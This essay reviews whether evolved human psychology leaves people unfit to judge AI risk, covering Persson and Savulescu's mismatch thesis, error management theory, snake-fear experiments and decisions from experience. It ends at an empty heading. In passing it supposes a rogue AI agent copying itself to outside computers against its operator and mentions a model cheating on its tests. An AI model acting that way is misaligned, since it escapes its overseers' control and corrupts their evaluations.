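# Whether evolved human psychology is fit to judge and respond to risks from advanced AI

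## The argument that people are unfit to handle AI risk

Human psychology evolved long before there were computers, and several philosophers think this leaves people badly prepared for artificial intelligence (AI). Sven Nyholm, who works on the ethics of robots, asked in the first chapter of his book *Humans and Robots* (2020) whether evolved human psychology is ready for a world increasingly full of robots and advanced AI. He repeated the question in *The World's Most Dangerous Idea*, a commentary that grew out of a May 2021 symposium, and tied it to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most people, he wrote, do not understand how advanced technologies work, and they underestimate what these systems can do in some ways and overestimate it in others. They also tend to respond to machines as if they had human qualities.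 He concluded that people must either take many precautions that they now neglect when they build such systems, or make themselves better at dealing with them.

Evolved psychology means the capacities for perceiving, feeling and deciding that natural selection shaped in human ancestors. Selection favours whatever helps an organism leave descendants, and an accurate picture of the world helps only sometimes. The Kone Foundation, a Finnish research funder, gives the example of people judging sounds behind them to be closer than they are, which is inaccurate but works well enough.

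The ancestral environment is the set of conditions under which most of this evolution took place. *Biomedical Moral Enhancement and Moral Progress* describes it as small, scattered groups of hunter-gatherers, many of them kin, armed with primitive weapons. A trait that worked there can work badly when conditions change. This is called evolutionary mismatch. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who have built an argument about technology on this idea, give two examples in *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement*. The craving for sugar and fat now makes people in industrial countries obese, and the fear of spiders persists in places where no spider has been dangerous for hundreds of generations.

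AI risk includes several kinds of danger. One is misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. A third is a gradual loss of human influence, in which people hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they have little say in how their economies and governments run. This can happen even if no user is malicious and every AI system follows instructions.

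Nyholm warns against thinking only of a superintelligent system that tries to take over. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched missiles. Protocol required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to pass the warning to his superiors so that they could prepare to retaliate. He judged it a false alarm and broke protocol. The danger came from how much weight the protocol gave to the system's output, not from misuse or loss of control of the system. The case also presents a difficulty for the view that human judgement is the weak part of such an arrangement, because Petrov's judgement was correct.

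### The mismatch thesis

Persson and Savulescu first made their case in a 2008 article. According to Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, they argue that scientific and technological progress can endanger the survival of the species and that human moral psychology is poorly suited to the modern environment. Persson and Savulescu (2011) restated the case in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, a reply to John Harris, a philosopher who supports cognitive enhancement (improving memory, reasoning or general intelligence beyond what is usual) and who had attacked their proposal to improve morality biologically. They wrote that for nearly all of human history, people lived in societies small enough for everybody to know everybody, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings and the immediate future. People now live in huge societies, and their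 technology affects the entire planet far into the future. Persson and Savulescu hypothesize, with support from evolutionary biology and psychology, that human moral psychology is still suited to the earlier conditions.

In *Unfit for the future*, a magazine article that shares its title with their book, Savulescu and Persson (2012) describe evolved human psychology. They say our ancestors lived in groups of no more than about 150 people. People with this psychology feel worse about causing harm than about failing to provide a benefit. They care most about the near future and a small circle of family and friends, and they mistrust strangers. They feel responsible for what they have plainly done themselves, but much less responsible for outcomes to which many people contributed. These dispositions keep the peace in a village, but they also leave nearly everyone feeling blameless when billions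 of people each add an undetectable amount of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere.

Persson and Savulescu argue that the mismatch is dangerous because harming is easier than benefiting. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Harris called the claim absurd and pointed to vaccination, which has saved enormous numbers of lives. Persson and Savulescu answered that the campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas spreading the disease takes less knowledge and less time. If they are right, each increase in human power raises the capacity to harm by more than the capacity to help. The most extreme case is what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody can confer a benefit of the same size, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile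 life will continue. The danger is real even if few people are wicked, since a population of billions will always contain a few who want to do harm on a large scale.

A small number of states acquired the power to destroy the world in the mid-twentieth century, through nuclear weapons. In the 2011 reply, Persson and Savulescu expect "many more people, perhaps millions" to acquire it in the twenty-first, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, the deployment of AI or cyberterrorism. This treats AI as a tool that people use, so the thesis in this form covers misuse, and extending it to loss of control takes further argument. Persson and Savulescu mainly hope to produce stronger concern for strangers, which is clearly relevant to whether somebody releases a weapon but much less relevant to whether an engineer notices that a system is pursuing the wrong goal.

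The worry that people are unfit to handle their own technology is older than the debate about AI. In 1956 the philosopher Günther Anders argued in *Reflections on the H Bomb* that people could now make things whose effects they could neither imagine nor feel, and he called for exercises to stretch the moral imagination. In *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), the novelist Arthur Koestler asked scientists for a drug that would reconcile the conflicting parts of the human brain, according to Time's *Request for Survival*.

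### The argument in numbered premises

Nyholm wrote his commentary on a book by Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a defender of transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to improve on human nature. Sorgner rejects Persson and Savulescu's proposal as paternalistic and coercive. Nyholm shares the worry about coercion, but he complains that Sorgner attacks the conclusion and has little to say about the steps that lead to it. Applied to AI, the steps are these:

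1. Life in small groups with simple tools shaped human threat perception and moral motivation.
2. AI risk has features that lay outside those conditions: no precedent, a slow or accelerating onset, vast scale, non-human agents, and a need for cooperation among strangers.
3. People therefore misjudge the risk, or fail to act on what they judge.
4. Education, law and institutions cannot correct this in time.
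5. Enhancement could.

Conclusion: enhancement is necessary.

This list combines claims from different authors. Persson and Savulescu argue for most of (1), (3) and (4), thinking mainly of climate change and weapons of mass destruction. Nyholm applies the argument to AI and adds the non-human agents in (2). Neither Nyholm nor Persson and Savulescu endorse the whole list in this strong form.

Two reviewers of Nyholm's book *Humans and Robots* doubt that the argument needs (1). In Nyholm's version, as Christoph Durt (2022) summarizes it, human minds and ethical and legal frameworks developed before robots and AI existed and are less than ideal for dealing with them. This poor fit puts people at risk, so Nyholm concludes that people must adapt either the machines to human minds or human minds to the machines. Durt accepts the conclusion but observes that it follows without the first step, because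 people who handle AI badly and are harmed as a result have reason to change something, whatever the cause of the problem. Martin Sand (2020), in the review *Sven Nyholm*, likewise wonders whether the book needs its debatable claims about human nature, when the challenge that robots pose to existing law and ethics is plain enough.

They are right as far as Nyholm's modest conclusion goes. The argument above depends more heavily on (1), because (1) supports (4). If people learned a bad habit from their culture, a better culture might remove it. Persson and Savulescu think that a good part of moral psychology is "hard-wired", meaning that it consists of genetically based traits that appear under normal social conditions, and they expect such traits to resist both argument and social reform. If (1) is false, or is true only of traits that change easily with circumstances, (4) loses much of its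 support. It therefore matters in practice whether anyone can test such claims about the evolutionary past.

Premise (3) allows for either of two failures, in judging a risk or in responding to it, and they call for different remedies. Judging a risk means forming beliefs about how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it could come. Responding means doing something about it, even though this takes some sacrifice. A person can fail to respond because they misjudged the danger, or can judge it correctly and still do nothing. Nyholm's examples are mostly of misjudgement, while Persson and Savulescu are mostly concerned with response. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of their 2012 book, they describe the enhancement they want as largely a matter of getting people to do what they already believe to be right.

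A drug that made people kinder would not help somebody who sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary. Persson and Savulescu grant something close to this in the same chapter, where they say they know of no remedy except "a traditional, cognitive one" for the bias towards the near future and the availability bias (judging an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind). Both biases matter a good deal for AI risk, which may lie some years off and has no precedent to call to mind.

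The case for (4) is partly historical. In the roughly 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers, morality has improved far less than technology. Persson and Savulescu allow that moral doctrine has improved, such as on race and sex. But conduct lags behind doctrine, because each generation must go through its moral training afresh, whereas anyone can quickly learn to operate a new machine. This comparison gives (4) some support by showing that morality has advanced more slowly than engineering, but it doesn't show how much moral improvement a given danger requires. Requiring companies to test their AI systems before release, for example, might need very little.

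Laws and institutions first need voters' support, and Savulescu and Persson doubt that politicians who propose costly measures for the sake of distant people will win a second term. They also reverse the jury theorem, a well-known defence of democracy. According to the theorem, if each voter has even a 51 per cent chance of being right, a majority of a very large electorate is almost certain to be right. But if shared biases push that figure below one half, the same mathematics makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. The reversal is valid, but its conclusion depends on whether voters are more likely to be right or wrong on a particular question. Savulescu and Persson offer a plausible guess about climate policy but no measurement, and the figure might be different for AI.

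### Necessary, or worth researching

The conclusion does not follow from the five premises without a sixth, that nothing else would work. Nyholm and Durt both leave open the option of fitting the machines to people, through safer design and precautions that developers do not yet take. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that somebody has to make developers take them, which requires law and institutions and so depends on (4). But this makes (4) much harder to defend, because it now has to rule out every remedy that leaves human nature as it is.

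"Enhancement" is also ambiguous here. Moral enhancement means improving people's moral motivation or judgement by any means, and for Persson and Savulescu it includes ordinary moral education. Moral bioenhancement means doing so by drugs, genetic change or other biomedical means. When they write in their 2012 chapter that significant moral enhancement "appears to be necessary" for the long-run survival of civilisation, they mean the broad kind, and they do not claim there that drugs are necessary. The argument above sets education aside in (4) before introducing enhancement in (5), so its conclusion must be about other means, which in practice are biomedical or cognitive.

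Persson and Savulescu are much more guarded about biomedical means. In their reply to Harris, they call traditional moral education "probably insufficient" and want biological methods "alongside the cognitive means", but they admit that the techniques are not imminent and may take too long to discover. In the 2012 chapter, they go further and say that moral bioenhancement may never be needed, because other means may pre-empt it, and that traditional education has a part to play, perhaps the largest. They do not think that even all kinds of moral enhancement together would be enough. A few people would still be bent on destruction, so they also call for extensive state surveillance, which would limit the right to privacy to some extent.

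By 2017 they were calling their proposal "cautious" as opposed to "confident", meaning that they considered biomedical means likely to be one indispensable means among others, rather than the most effective ones. "Indispensable" is still a strong word, given that they say in the same article that they are not confident anyone will find safe and effective means in the foreseeable future. Their most consistent claim is that the human predicament is serious enough to justify research into every promising remedy, including biomedical ones.

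That claim requires only that education and institutions might fall short, that biomedical means might help, and that researching them does not cost too much. These assumptions are far weaker than the five premises. Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, who think Persson and Savulescu underrate cultural change, readily accept the claim but find it not very interesting, because it leaves open how much priority such research deserves. Persson and Savulescu reply that writers such as Harris deny that biomedical means have any role in moral improvement.

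## What it means for a mind to be adapted to a threat

Premise (1) is the historical claim that life in small groups with simple tools shaped how people perceive threats. Nobody observed this happening, so supporters have to infer it from how people and other animals behave now. The strength of that inference depends on what kind of trait they think they have found.

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to survive or reproduce. A by-product is a trait that came along with an adaptation but gave no such help itself. The whiteness of bones, for example, is a by-product of the minerals that make them strong. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006), a paper on why selection might favour biased minds, discusses people's readiness to suppose that somebody is behind an unexplained event, such as twigs lying in an oddly neat row. This readiness may be an adaptation,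 since that somebody could be hostile, and several researchers have proposed that belief in gods is a by-product of it. Adaptations and by-products can both be mismatched, because evolutionary mismatch concerns how well a trait suits its present surroundings, whatever its origin.

Establishing a mismatch requires showing that ancestors faced a recurring problem, that the mind uses some cue to deal with it, that the environment has changed so the cue no longer tracks the problem, and that people do measurably worse as a result. The craving for sugar meets all four conditions. Ancestors needed calories, sweetness marked the foods that had them, factories now make sweet food cheaply, and doctors can measure the resulting weight gain.

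Claims about AI meet the third requirement but usually fall short of the others. Advanced AI is certainly new, but people cope with many new things, including driving at speeds no ancestor reached. A defender of premise (1) has to name a cue that once signalled this sort of danger and is now missing or misleading, and then measure the resulting error. Persson and Savulescu come fairly close with their account of why people feel blameless for climate change, in which the cue is having visibly caused harm. But they don't measure the error. They infer it from weak climate policy, which has other possible causes, such as each country's interest in letting the others cut emissions.

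### The price of a false alarm

Error management is the theory that selection favours whichever error, false alarm or miss, costs less. The rule behind it takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose an animal hears a rustle, and the probability that it comes from a predator is p. If the animal flees and there was no predator, it pays a, the cost of a false alarm. If it stays and there was one, it pays m, the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of fleeing is then (1 − p)a, and the expected cost of staying is pm. Fleeing is cheaper when pm is greater than (1 − p)a, which rearranges to:

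p > a / (a + m)

If a false alarm and a miss do equal harm, the animal should flee only when a predator is more likely than not. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm (a = 1) and a miss does 99 (m = 99), it should flee at any probability above 1 per cent. At exactly 1 per cent, fleeing and staying do equal harm on average, because 99 of every 100 alarms are false and together they do as much harm as the one miss they prevent.

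The physician Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with a detector that goes off over burnt toast so long as it never misses a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that uses 100 calories to run from a possible lion and loses 10,000 if it is attacked. Running uses the 100 calories whether or not the lion is there, so the threshold is 100/10,000, again 1 per cent. This is the same rule as the one above if m stands for the extra loss from a miss, which is 9,900 calories. Nesse adds that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms, but that holds only for noises right at the threshold. Louder noises also make the animal run, and more of those alarms are real.

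Haselton and Nettle work through a case with nine sticks for every snake, in which jumping away from a stick does 1 unit of harm. If a bite does 50, the animal should jump even at a shape that a stick would produce more than five times as often as a snake would. Because sticks are also nine times as common, the chance that such a shape is a snake is only about 2 per cent. This is the threshold for jumping, a/(a + m), where a is the harm from a false alarm and m is the harm from a missed snake. If snakes are rare and a bite does little harm, the animal should need strong evidence before it jumps. Johnson et al. (2013) describe the result in everyday life, where people sometimes mistake sticks for snakes but rarely mistake snakes for sticks.

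The rule can also favour optimism. When people lose little by trying and failing but a lot by doing nothing, Haselton and Nettle expect them to overestimate their control over events. That bias would be a problem in someone building a technology whose failure could do serious harm.

The rule implies that people will be too alarmed by AI dangers that carry an ancestral cue of serious danger, because the threshold for alarm is so low, and will not be alarmed by those that carry no such cue. A mechanism tuned to rustles and angry faces would not respond to a page of statistics, even if they put the chance of disaster at 30 per cent. Selection also could not have tuned any mechanism to human extinction, because it works on losses that recur over many generations, and extinction happens only once.

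This second consequence follows only if people cannot work out p by other means, an assumption the formula does not include. McKay and Efferson distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief, which the theory's supporters tend to conflate. Someone who leaves the building at every fire alarm may accurately believe that there is probably no fire, even though their behaviour leans towards caution. Selection would need to distort belief only if people could not hold accurate probabilities and act on them cautiously. So error management better supports a claim about how people respond to danger than a claim that they misjudge it, and premise (3) depends on both claims.

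### Snakes, guns and syringes

Snakes are the best-studied case of a threat to which people may have adapted. *The Malicious Serpent* (Öhman and Mineka, 2003) cites a survey of New Englanders in which 38 per cent of women and 12 per cent of men reported an intense fear of snakes, making it the most common intense fear. The paper also reviews experiments that paired pictures with mild electric shocks. People who received shocks with pictures of snakes or spiders later sweated more at the pictures, and for longer, than people who received them with pictures of flowers or mushrooms. In other experiments, the pictures and shocks came in random order, but participants still believed that snakes and shocks had gone together. They formed no such belief about damaged electrical equipment, although they had rated it a better match for shocks than snakes were.

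People hear frightening things about snakes all their lives, so these results could be due to culture. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested 22 laboratory-raised monkeys, which had heard no such things. They showed them videotapes of a monkey behaving fearfully, edited so that it seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. After 12 sessions, they put the real objects in front of the viewers, timed how long each one took to reach over them for food, and counted signs of fear such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage. Monkeys that had watched the snake tapes had become fearful and slow to reach for the food, while those that had watched the same behavior with flowers had not. A second experiment, on 20 monkeys, found the same difference between a toy crocodile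 and a toy rabbit, so it is not just that animals are easier to fear than plants.

These samples are small, but the design makes the results hard to explain away. It also shows that the monkeys inherited a readiness to learn fear of some things and not others. They were not afraid of snakes at first and had to learn the fear from another monkey.

Evidence that people also see snakes faster is weaker. Brosch and Sharma (2005), in *The Role of Fear-Relevant Stimuli in Visual Search*, asked 63 students to decide whether one picture in a grid of four or nine was out of place. If a picture grabs attention by itself, surrounding it with more pictures should not slow the search. Search times barely changed between the small and large grids for snakes and spiders (1,137 and 1,128 milliseconds) or for guns and syringes (1,134 and 1,138), but they rose for flowers and mushrooms (1,291 to 1,395). On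 this evidence, a danger that people have only learned about can attract attention as well as an ancient one. However, Brosch and Sharma note that the students seem to have found guns and syringes more threatening than snakes and spiders, which could have hidden an evolved advantage in spotting the animals.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results. *Spider vs. guns* reports an attention bias towards spiders but not guns, though the guns were shown in people's hands and the spiders alone. In *Guns N' Snakes* (2023), people responded faster to guns than to snakes overall, but no faster to guns than to similar harmless objects, so the speed may have had little to do with danger.

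Zsido, Hout and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, think the usual method is at fault. Most earlier studies used tidy displays of a few pictures and showed a threat on at least half of the trials, whereas real snakes are rare and real scenes are cluttered. Zsido and colleagues ran two experiments on 224 people in all, with 32 objects scattered over the screen and a target on as few as 10 per cent of trials. They preregistered the prediction that people would find snakes faster than rabbits, but people found snakes more slowly.

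Field evidence supports the same conclusion. *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* (Coelho, Suttiwan et al., 2019) reports that observers with more than 20 years' experience miss over three-quarters of the above-ground snakes around them, even in flat country with little vegetation. A strike usually takes less than a tenth of a second, while pressing a key in response to a picture of a snake takes about four-tenths, so fast detection could help only someone more than a step away. Coelho and colleagues acknowledge that snakes may be so well camouflaged because primates became so good at spotting them, but they think the evidence favours flexible learning over a dedicated snake detector.

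The evolutionary account also allows for flexible learning. In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Öhman and Mineka (2001) proposed an evolved "fear module", a brain system that responds automatically to ancient dangers and is largely outside conscious control. In a 2003 paper, they added that a very wide range of other things can come to trigger the module through experience, though ancient dangers do so more easily. On this view, evolution makes some threats easier to learn to fear but rules none out, so it constrains us much less than Persson and Savulescu's term "hard-wired" suggests.

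People easily learn to fear syringes because the pain comes seconds after they see one. Film and television constantly pair guns with injury. Few people have had a comparable experience of losing control of an AI system, and people who see their software work well every day learn to trust it.

### What sets off the alarm

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has proposed that a threat needs four features to alarm people: it comes from somebody who means harm, offends their moral feelings, endangers them now rather than years ahead, and arrives suddenly. He made the argument in a Los Angeles Times essay on why global warming worries people so little, reprinted in his blog post *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). People worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody in a year, than about influenza, which killed at least a quarter of a million, because people send anthrax deliberately.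 They don't notice slow change, so drivers in Los Angeles put up with an increase in traffic over decades that would have caused an uproar had it happened in a day.

Gilbert was writing about the climate, but his list also separates AI risks quite clearly, as three cases illustrate. In the first, criminals use an AI system to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone and ask for money. In the second, an AI agent copies itself to outside computers and works against the company that runs it. In the third, humans gradually lose influence as officials and firms hand decisions over to AI systems.

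| Trigger | AI-run fraud | Rogue agent | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Yes | Yes, if people see it as having aims | No |
| Immoral | Yes | Partly: it is unclear whom to blame | No: each step looks sensible |
| Immediate | Yes | Only once it acts | No |
| Abrupt | Yes | Probably | No |

The fraud has all four features, while the slow loss of influence has none. If Gilbert is right, the public will be more alarmed by AI risks that have more of these features, regardless of how dangerous the risks are. But the features can't cause alarm until people notice them. During the fraudulent call, the victim hears a familiar voice in trouble, which is a cue for trust, and becomes alarmed only after discovering the theft.

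Gilbert's list is plausible, but it comes from an essay and has not been tested the way snake fear has. He wrote it in reply to an editor who asked why people were not more worried, and he recalls that the answers came quickly. A threat also doesn't seem to need every item on the list to provoke a strong response. Most people saw no villain behind COVID-19, yet governments closed schools and borders within weeks.

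People can also supply a missing trigger. In an interview carried by Spokane Public Radio, Gilbert agreed that the activist Greta Thunberg had done this by presenting climate change as a wrong that one generation does to another. He said that people can appeal to the brain even though they can't rewire it. A campaigner could do the same for the slow loss of influence by naming who gains from each step. If that worked, it would count against premise (4).

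### Fear of AI as an evolved mistake

Error management can also be used against the argument. If evolution made people jumpy, the fear of AI may itself be a false alarm. *Irrational AI-nxiety*, an essay by a psychologist in Quillette, makes this case. Before there were courts and police, strangers were often dangerous, so selection favoured wariness at the least sign of them. People were warier of strangers who seemed more capable. The tracks of twenty people are more frightening than the tracks of one, and a sophisticated weapon is more frightening than a fishing pole. The essay argues that a powerful AI sets off the same reaction because it is an unknown mind of great ability. It finds this reaction in stories about aliens and ghosts too, in which aliens cross the galaxy to conquer and plunder, as human enemies would, and the dead become single-minded killers without explanation.

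This is a quite convincing explanation of why films about murderous robots work, but it is little evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because people can have an irrational fear of something that is also a real threat. By the rule derived above, it can be right for an alarm to sound even when 99 in 100 such alarms are false, and we find out whether this one is false by examining the danger.

The essay also argues for calm on the grounds that intelligence does not bring aggression with it. Pandas are no stupider than fiercer bears, it argues, and people bred dogs to be both clever and tame, so engineers will likewise give AI whatever temperament they wish. That conclusion needs evidence from engineering, and it addresses only the worry that AI will be aggressive. An AI system with no aggression could do great harm by competently pursuing a goal that its designers specified badly, and the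 slow loss of human influence does not require a hostile system either. The essay's forecast that human-like AI is unlikely for decades also now looks wrong.

The two uses of the theory are compatible because they concern different cues. The same person could be too frightened of a robot with red eyes and not frightened enough of an automated ministry. ProSocial World's *Making the right mistakes* suggests a more practical use: people facing problems such as climate change or weapons of mass destruction can deliberately compare the losses from the two errors. For AI, this would mean estimating the losses from a needless precaution, including delayed benefits, and comparing them with the losses from a disaster, regardless of the evolutionary origin of anyone's fear.

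### Objections to evolutionary explanations

A theory that can explain both fear and complacency about the same technology is open to an old criticism. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of assuming that every trait is an adaptation and of inventing a new story about its purpose whenever the last one failed. They compared by-products of evolution to spandrels, the tapering spaces that form where a dome rests on arches. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice result from the building's structure, though a visitor might think they were designed for the mosaics that now fill them. In *Adapting Minds* (2005), the philosopher David Buller made a related case against evolutionary psychology, arguing that nobody knows enough about the lives of early humans to say in detail which problems their minds had to solve, and that human psychology has kept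 evolving since the Stone Age.

The best reply points to predictions that could have failed. Cook and Mineka chose the crocodile and the rabbit before they knew how the monkeys would react. Haselton and Nettle give another example. Many animals learn to avoid a food after getting sick once, even if the sickness comes long after the meal. If this is an adaptation to a varied diet, a species that eats only one food, always fresh, should lack it. Vampire bats, which drink only fresh blood, do lack it. As for Buller's first point, error management requires only rough facts about the past, such as that venomous snakes and hostile strangers existed. His second point does weaken the idea that the mind stopped changing in the Stone Age, but evolution since then would not help people much with AI, which has existed for less than a century.

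These replies support claims about the fear of snakes and the avoidance of bad food, but not claims about AI, which nobody has tested in the same way. A fair test would describe the same AI disaster to two groups, with the same probability and number of deaths, but include a culprit in only one version. Gilbert's list implies that the group told about a culprit would be more alarmed. If the groups did not differ, that would be evidence against the first item on the list.

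Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies rules of thumb, objects to the habit of calling people irrational. He holds that a way of thinking is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it, even if it breaks the rules of logic or probability. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, cite him and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as attributing some supposed irrationalities to badly designed experiments. In Gigerenzer's best-known demonstration, many people who misinterpret a medical test when given percentages interpret it correctly when given the same information as counts of patients.

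This weakens premise (4) but not premise (1), since changing how experts present a risk is far easier than changing the people who hear about it. It is less reassuring about dangers for which experts have no counts to present. Haselton and Buss would add that a bias need not be a flaw, because it may have served our ancestors well. But they measure success by the number of descendants, while someone who wants to avoid an AI disaster measures it differently.

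The strongest objection is that culture is itself a human adaptation to novelty. People settled deserts and the Arctic without evolving a new mind for each, because they learned from one another and passed on what worked. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that feeds many people in the Amazon but contains cyanide. Simple boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but leaves enough poison to cause illness years later. The Tukano people make the root safe by grating, washing and boiling it over several days, and the cooks need not know why this works. They routinely manage this danger even though it is slow, invisible and nobody's fault, and so has none of Gilbert's triggers.

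Evolutionary psychologists can answer that cultural learning is also biased. Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned from one another, yet they learned to fear snakes but not flowers. The manioc case shows that tradition can overcome a missing cue, but this probably took many generations of trial and error in communities that survived their mistakes. Whether people can learn about AI in the same way depends on how much time they have and whether the early mistakes are small.

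## Judging rare and unprecedented events

People can learn about a danger by trial and error only if it occurs during the trials. The Tukano had generations to see what badly prepared manioc does. But a person may never experience a rare danger, and nobody has experienced an unprecedented one. How people judge such dangers depends a good deal on whether they have read the odds or had to learn them from experience.

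### Reading the odds and learning them

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people choose when they know the odds. They could go by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. According to the theory, they instead multiply each outcome's value by a decision weight, and small probabilities get more weight than they should. In the 1992 version, the weight of a loss with probability p is:

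w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

People treat a 1 per cent chance of a loss as if it were about 4 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance as if it were 17. They give larger probabilities too little weight, treating an even chance as about 45 per cent. These weights describe choices and need not match beliefs. Someone may know that the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000 and still pay far more than the expected loss to insure against it. When researchers put most of the 1979 questions to about 4,000 people in 19 countries, nearly all of the original results replicated, though most were weaker.

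People behave differently when they have to discover the odds themselves. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave the same gambles to two groups of 50 students in Haifa. One group read a description of each gamble. The other group saw two buttons on a screen, and each press drew one outcome from that button's gamble. These students could press as often as they liked before choosing a button for a final draw for real money.

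In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. It was chosen by 36 per cent of the students who read the odds and 72 per cent of those who learned from experience by pressing buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem, the rare outcome had less influence on the students who had learned from experience.

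These students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59 per cent. Relying on recent draws tends to reduce the influence of rare outcomes, because they are unlikely to have occurred recently.

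The gap is smaller in the research as a whole. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found a gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a safe option. When both options were gambles, it nearly disappeared on one measure and was much smaller on the other.

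This matters for AI because people disagree about which kind of choice they face. To somebody who thinks that delaying a powerful system brings a modest, certain loss, releasing it looks like the gamble with the 32-point loss. Others think that delay could let a less careful rival get ahead, which makes both options gambles, and the experiments give much less reason to expect a gap in that case. The experiments also differ greatly from AI policy in other ways. The largest possible loss in Haifa was 64 cents, and *The future of decisions from experience* (2023) points out that most of the experiments use a simplified task with two options and numerical feedback.

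### What a clean record shows

Suppose a danger has a 1 per cent chance of occurring on each of 20 independent trials. The chance that it never occurs is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. If 100 people each go through 20 trials, about 82 of them never see it. The other 18 or so see it at least once, which is a rate of 5 per cent or more, at least five times the true figure. The average rate across all 100 people is still about 1 per cent, even though most of them see the danger too rarely and a few see it far too often.

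Twenty clean trials are therefore weak evidence of safety. Even if the danger struck in 14 per cent of trials, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of not seeing it in 20 trials. It would take about 300 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1 per cent danger at least once.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples explain the gap between choices made from description and choices made from experience. They held that choices from experience fit prospect theory once researchers account for the outcomes each person saw. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, answer that people give rare events too little weight even after allowing for small samples. The pooled data give each side some support. Wulff and colleagues found that people missed at least one possible outcome in 36 per cent of trials, and they consider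 small samples the largest cause of the gap. But when they looked only at cases where the frequencies people saw closely matched the true probabilities, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

To the extent that small samples cause the mistake, premise (1) adds little to the explanation, because any learner with limited time would make the same mistake, whatever its ancestors went through. Hertwig and colleagues cite a finding that bumblebees searching for food also give rare events too little weight. Human intuition about frequencies is not obviously poor either. Schulze and Hertwig observe in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions* that even babies are surprisingly capable of learning statistics, while adults often reason badly about probability in experiments.

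Institutions can make up for an individual's small sample by pooling records from many people. A pilot may never encounter a particular engine fault, but a regulator with records from millions of flights will. Premise (4) therefore looks weak for dangers that recur, but stronger for dangers that have never happened, because there are no records to pool.

Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody can have lived through it. Anyone who checks the record will find no past human extinction, whether the yearly risk was one in a million or one in a hundred, so they cannot tell from the record alone whether the risk is low or high. Philosophers dispute how far this reasoning goes, since a high yearly risk would make it surprising that humanity has lasted so long. People can also learn about the risk from near misses and the fate of other species.

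An AI disaster might leave survivors, but the past record is still a poor guide to its likelihood, because nobody has lived with machines that greatly surpass people and could resist correction. Safe conversations with a chatbot are little evidence about the safety of a later system with more ability and more access. But they are the experience people have, and experience can override a warning. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They tended to accept the certain loss at first, but came to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback.

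### Why global warming failed to frighten people

The psychologist Elke Weber, one of the four researchers behind the Haifa experiment, has used the same idea to explain public calm about the climate. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) argues that worry drives people to protect themselves, and that personal experience produces worry more effectively than statistics do. In 2006, few people in the continental United States had noticed serious harm from warming, so those who went by their own experience would feel little alarm most of the time and too much just after a disaster. Climate scientists, by contrast, had seen the changes in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, and their training had taught them to rely on models.

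Weber also gives an evolutionary explanation like Gilbert's, that fast emotional alarm works for ancient kinds of danger but not for complex, delayed ones. People can analyse these instead, but analysis is slow and they have to learn it. Weber suggests giving people concrete simulations of what warming would do to places they care about. This could backfire, because people who worry more about one danger may worry less about others. Worry alone also may not lead people to act well.

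The idea applies fairly easily to AI, since an engineer who has watched a model cheat on its tests has, like the scientist in the Arctic, had an experience that most users have not. But people who are more alarmed do not always judge better. Weber also describes parents who refuse a common vaccination after reading that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure following it. Their doctors, who have seen thousands of children vaccinated without trouble, strongly recommend it. The doctors judge well because they have so much direct experience of the vaccination. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could escape human control.

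### Past floods and imagined limits

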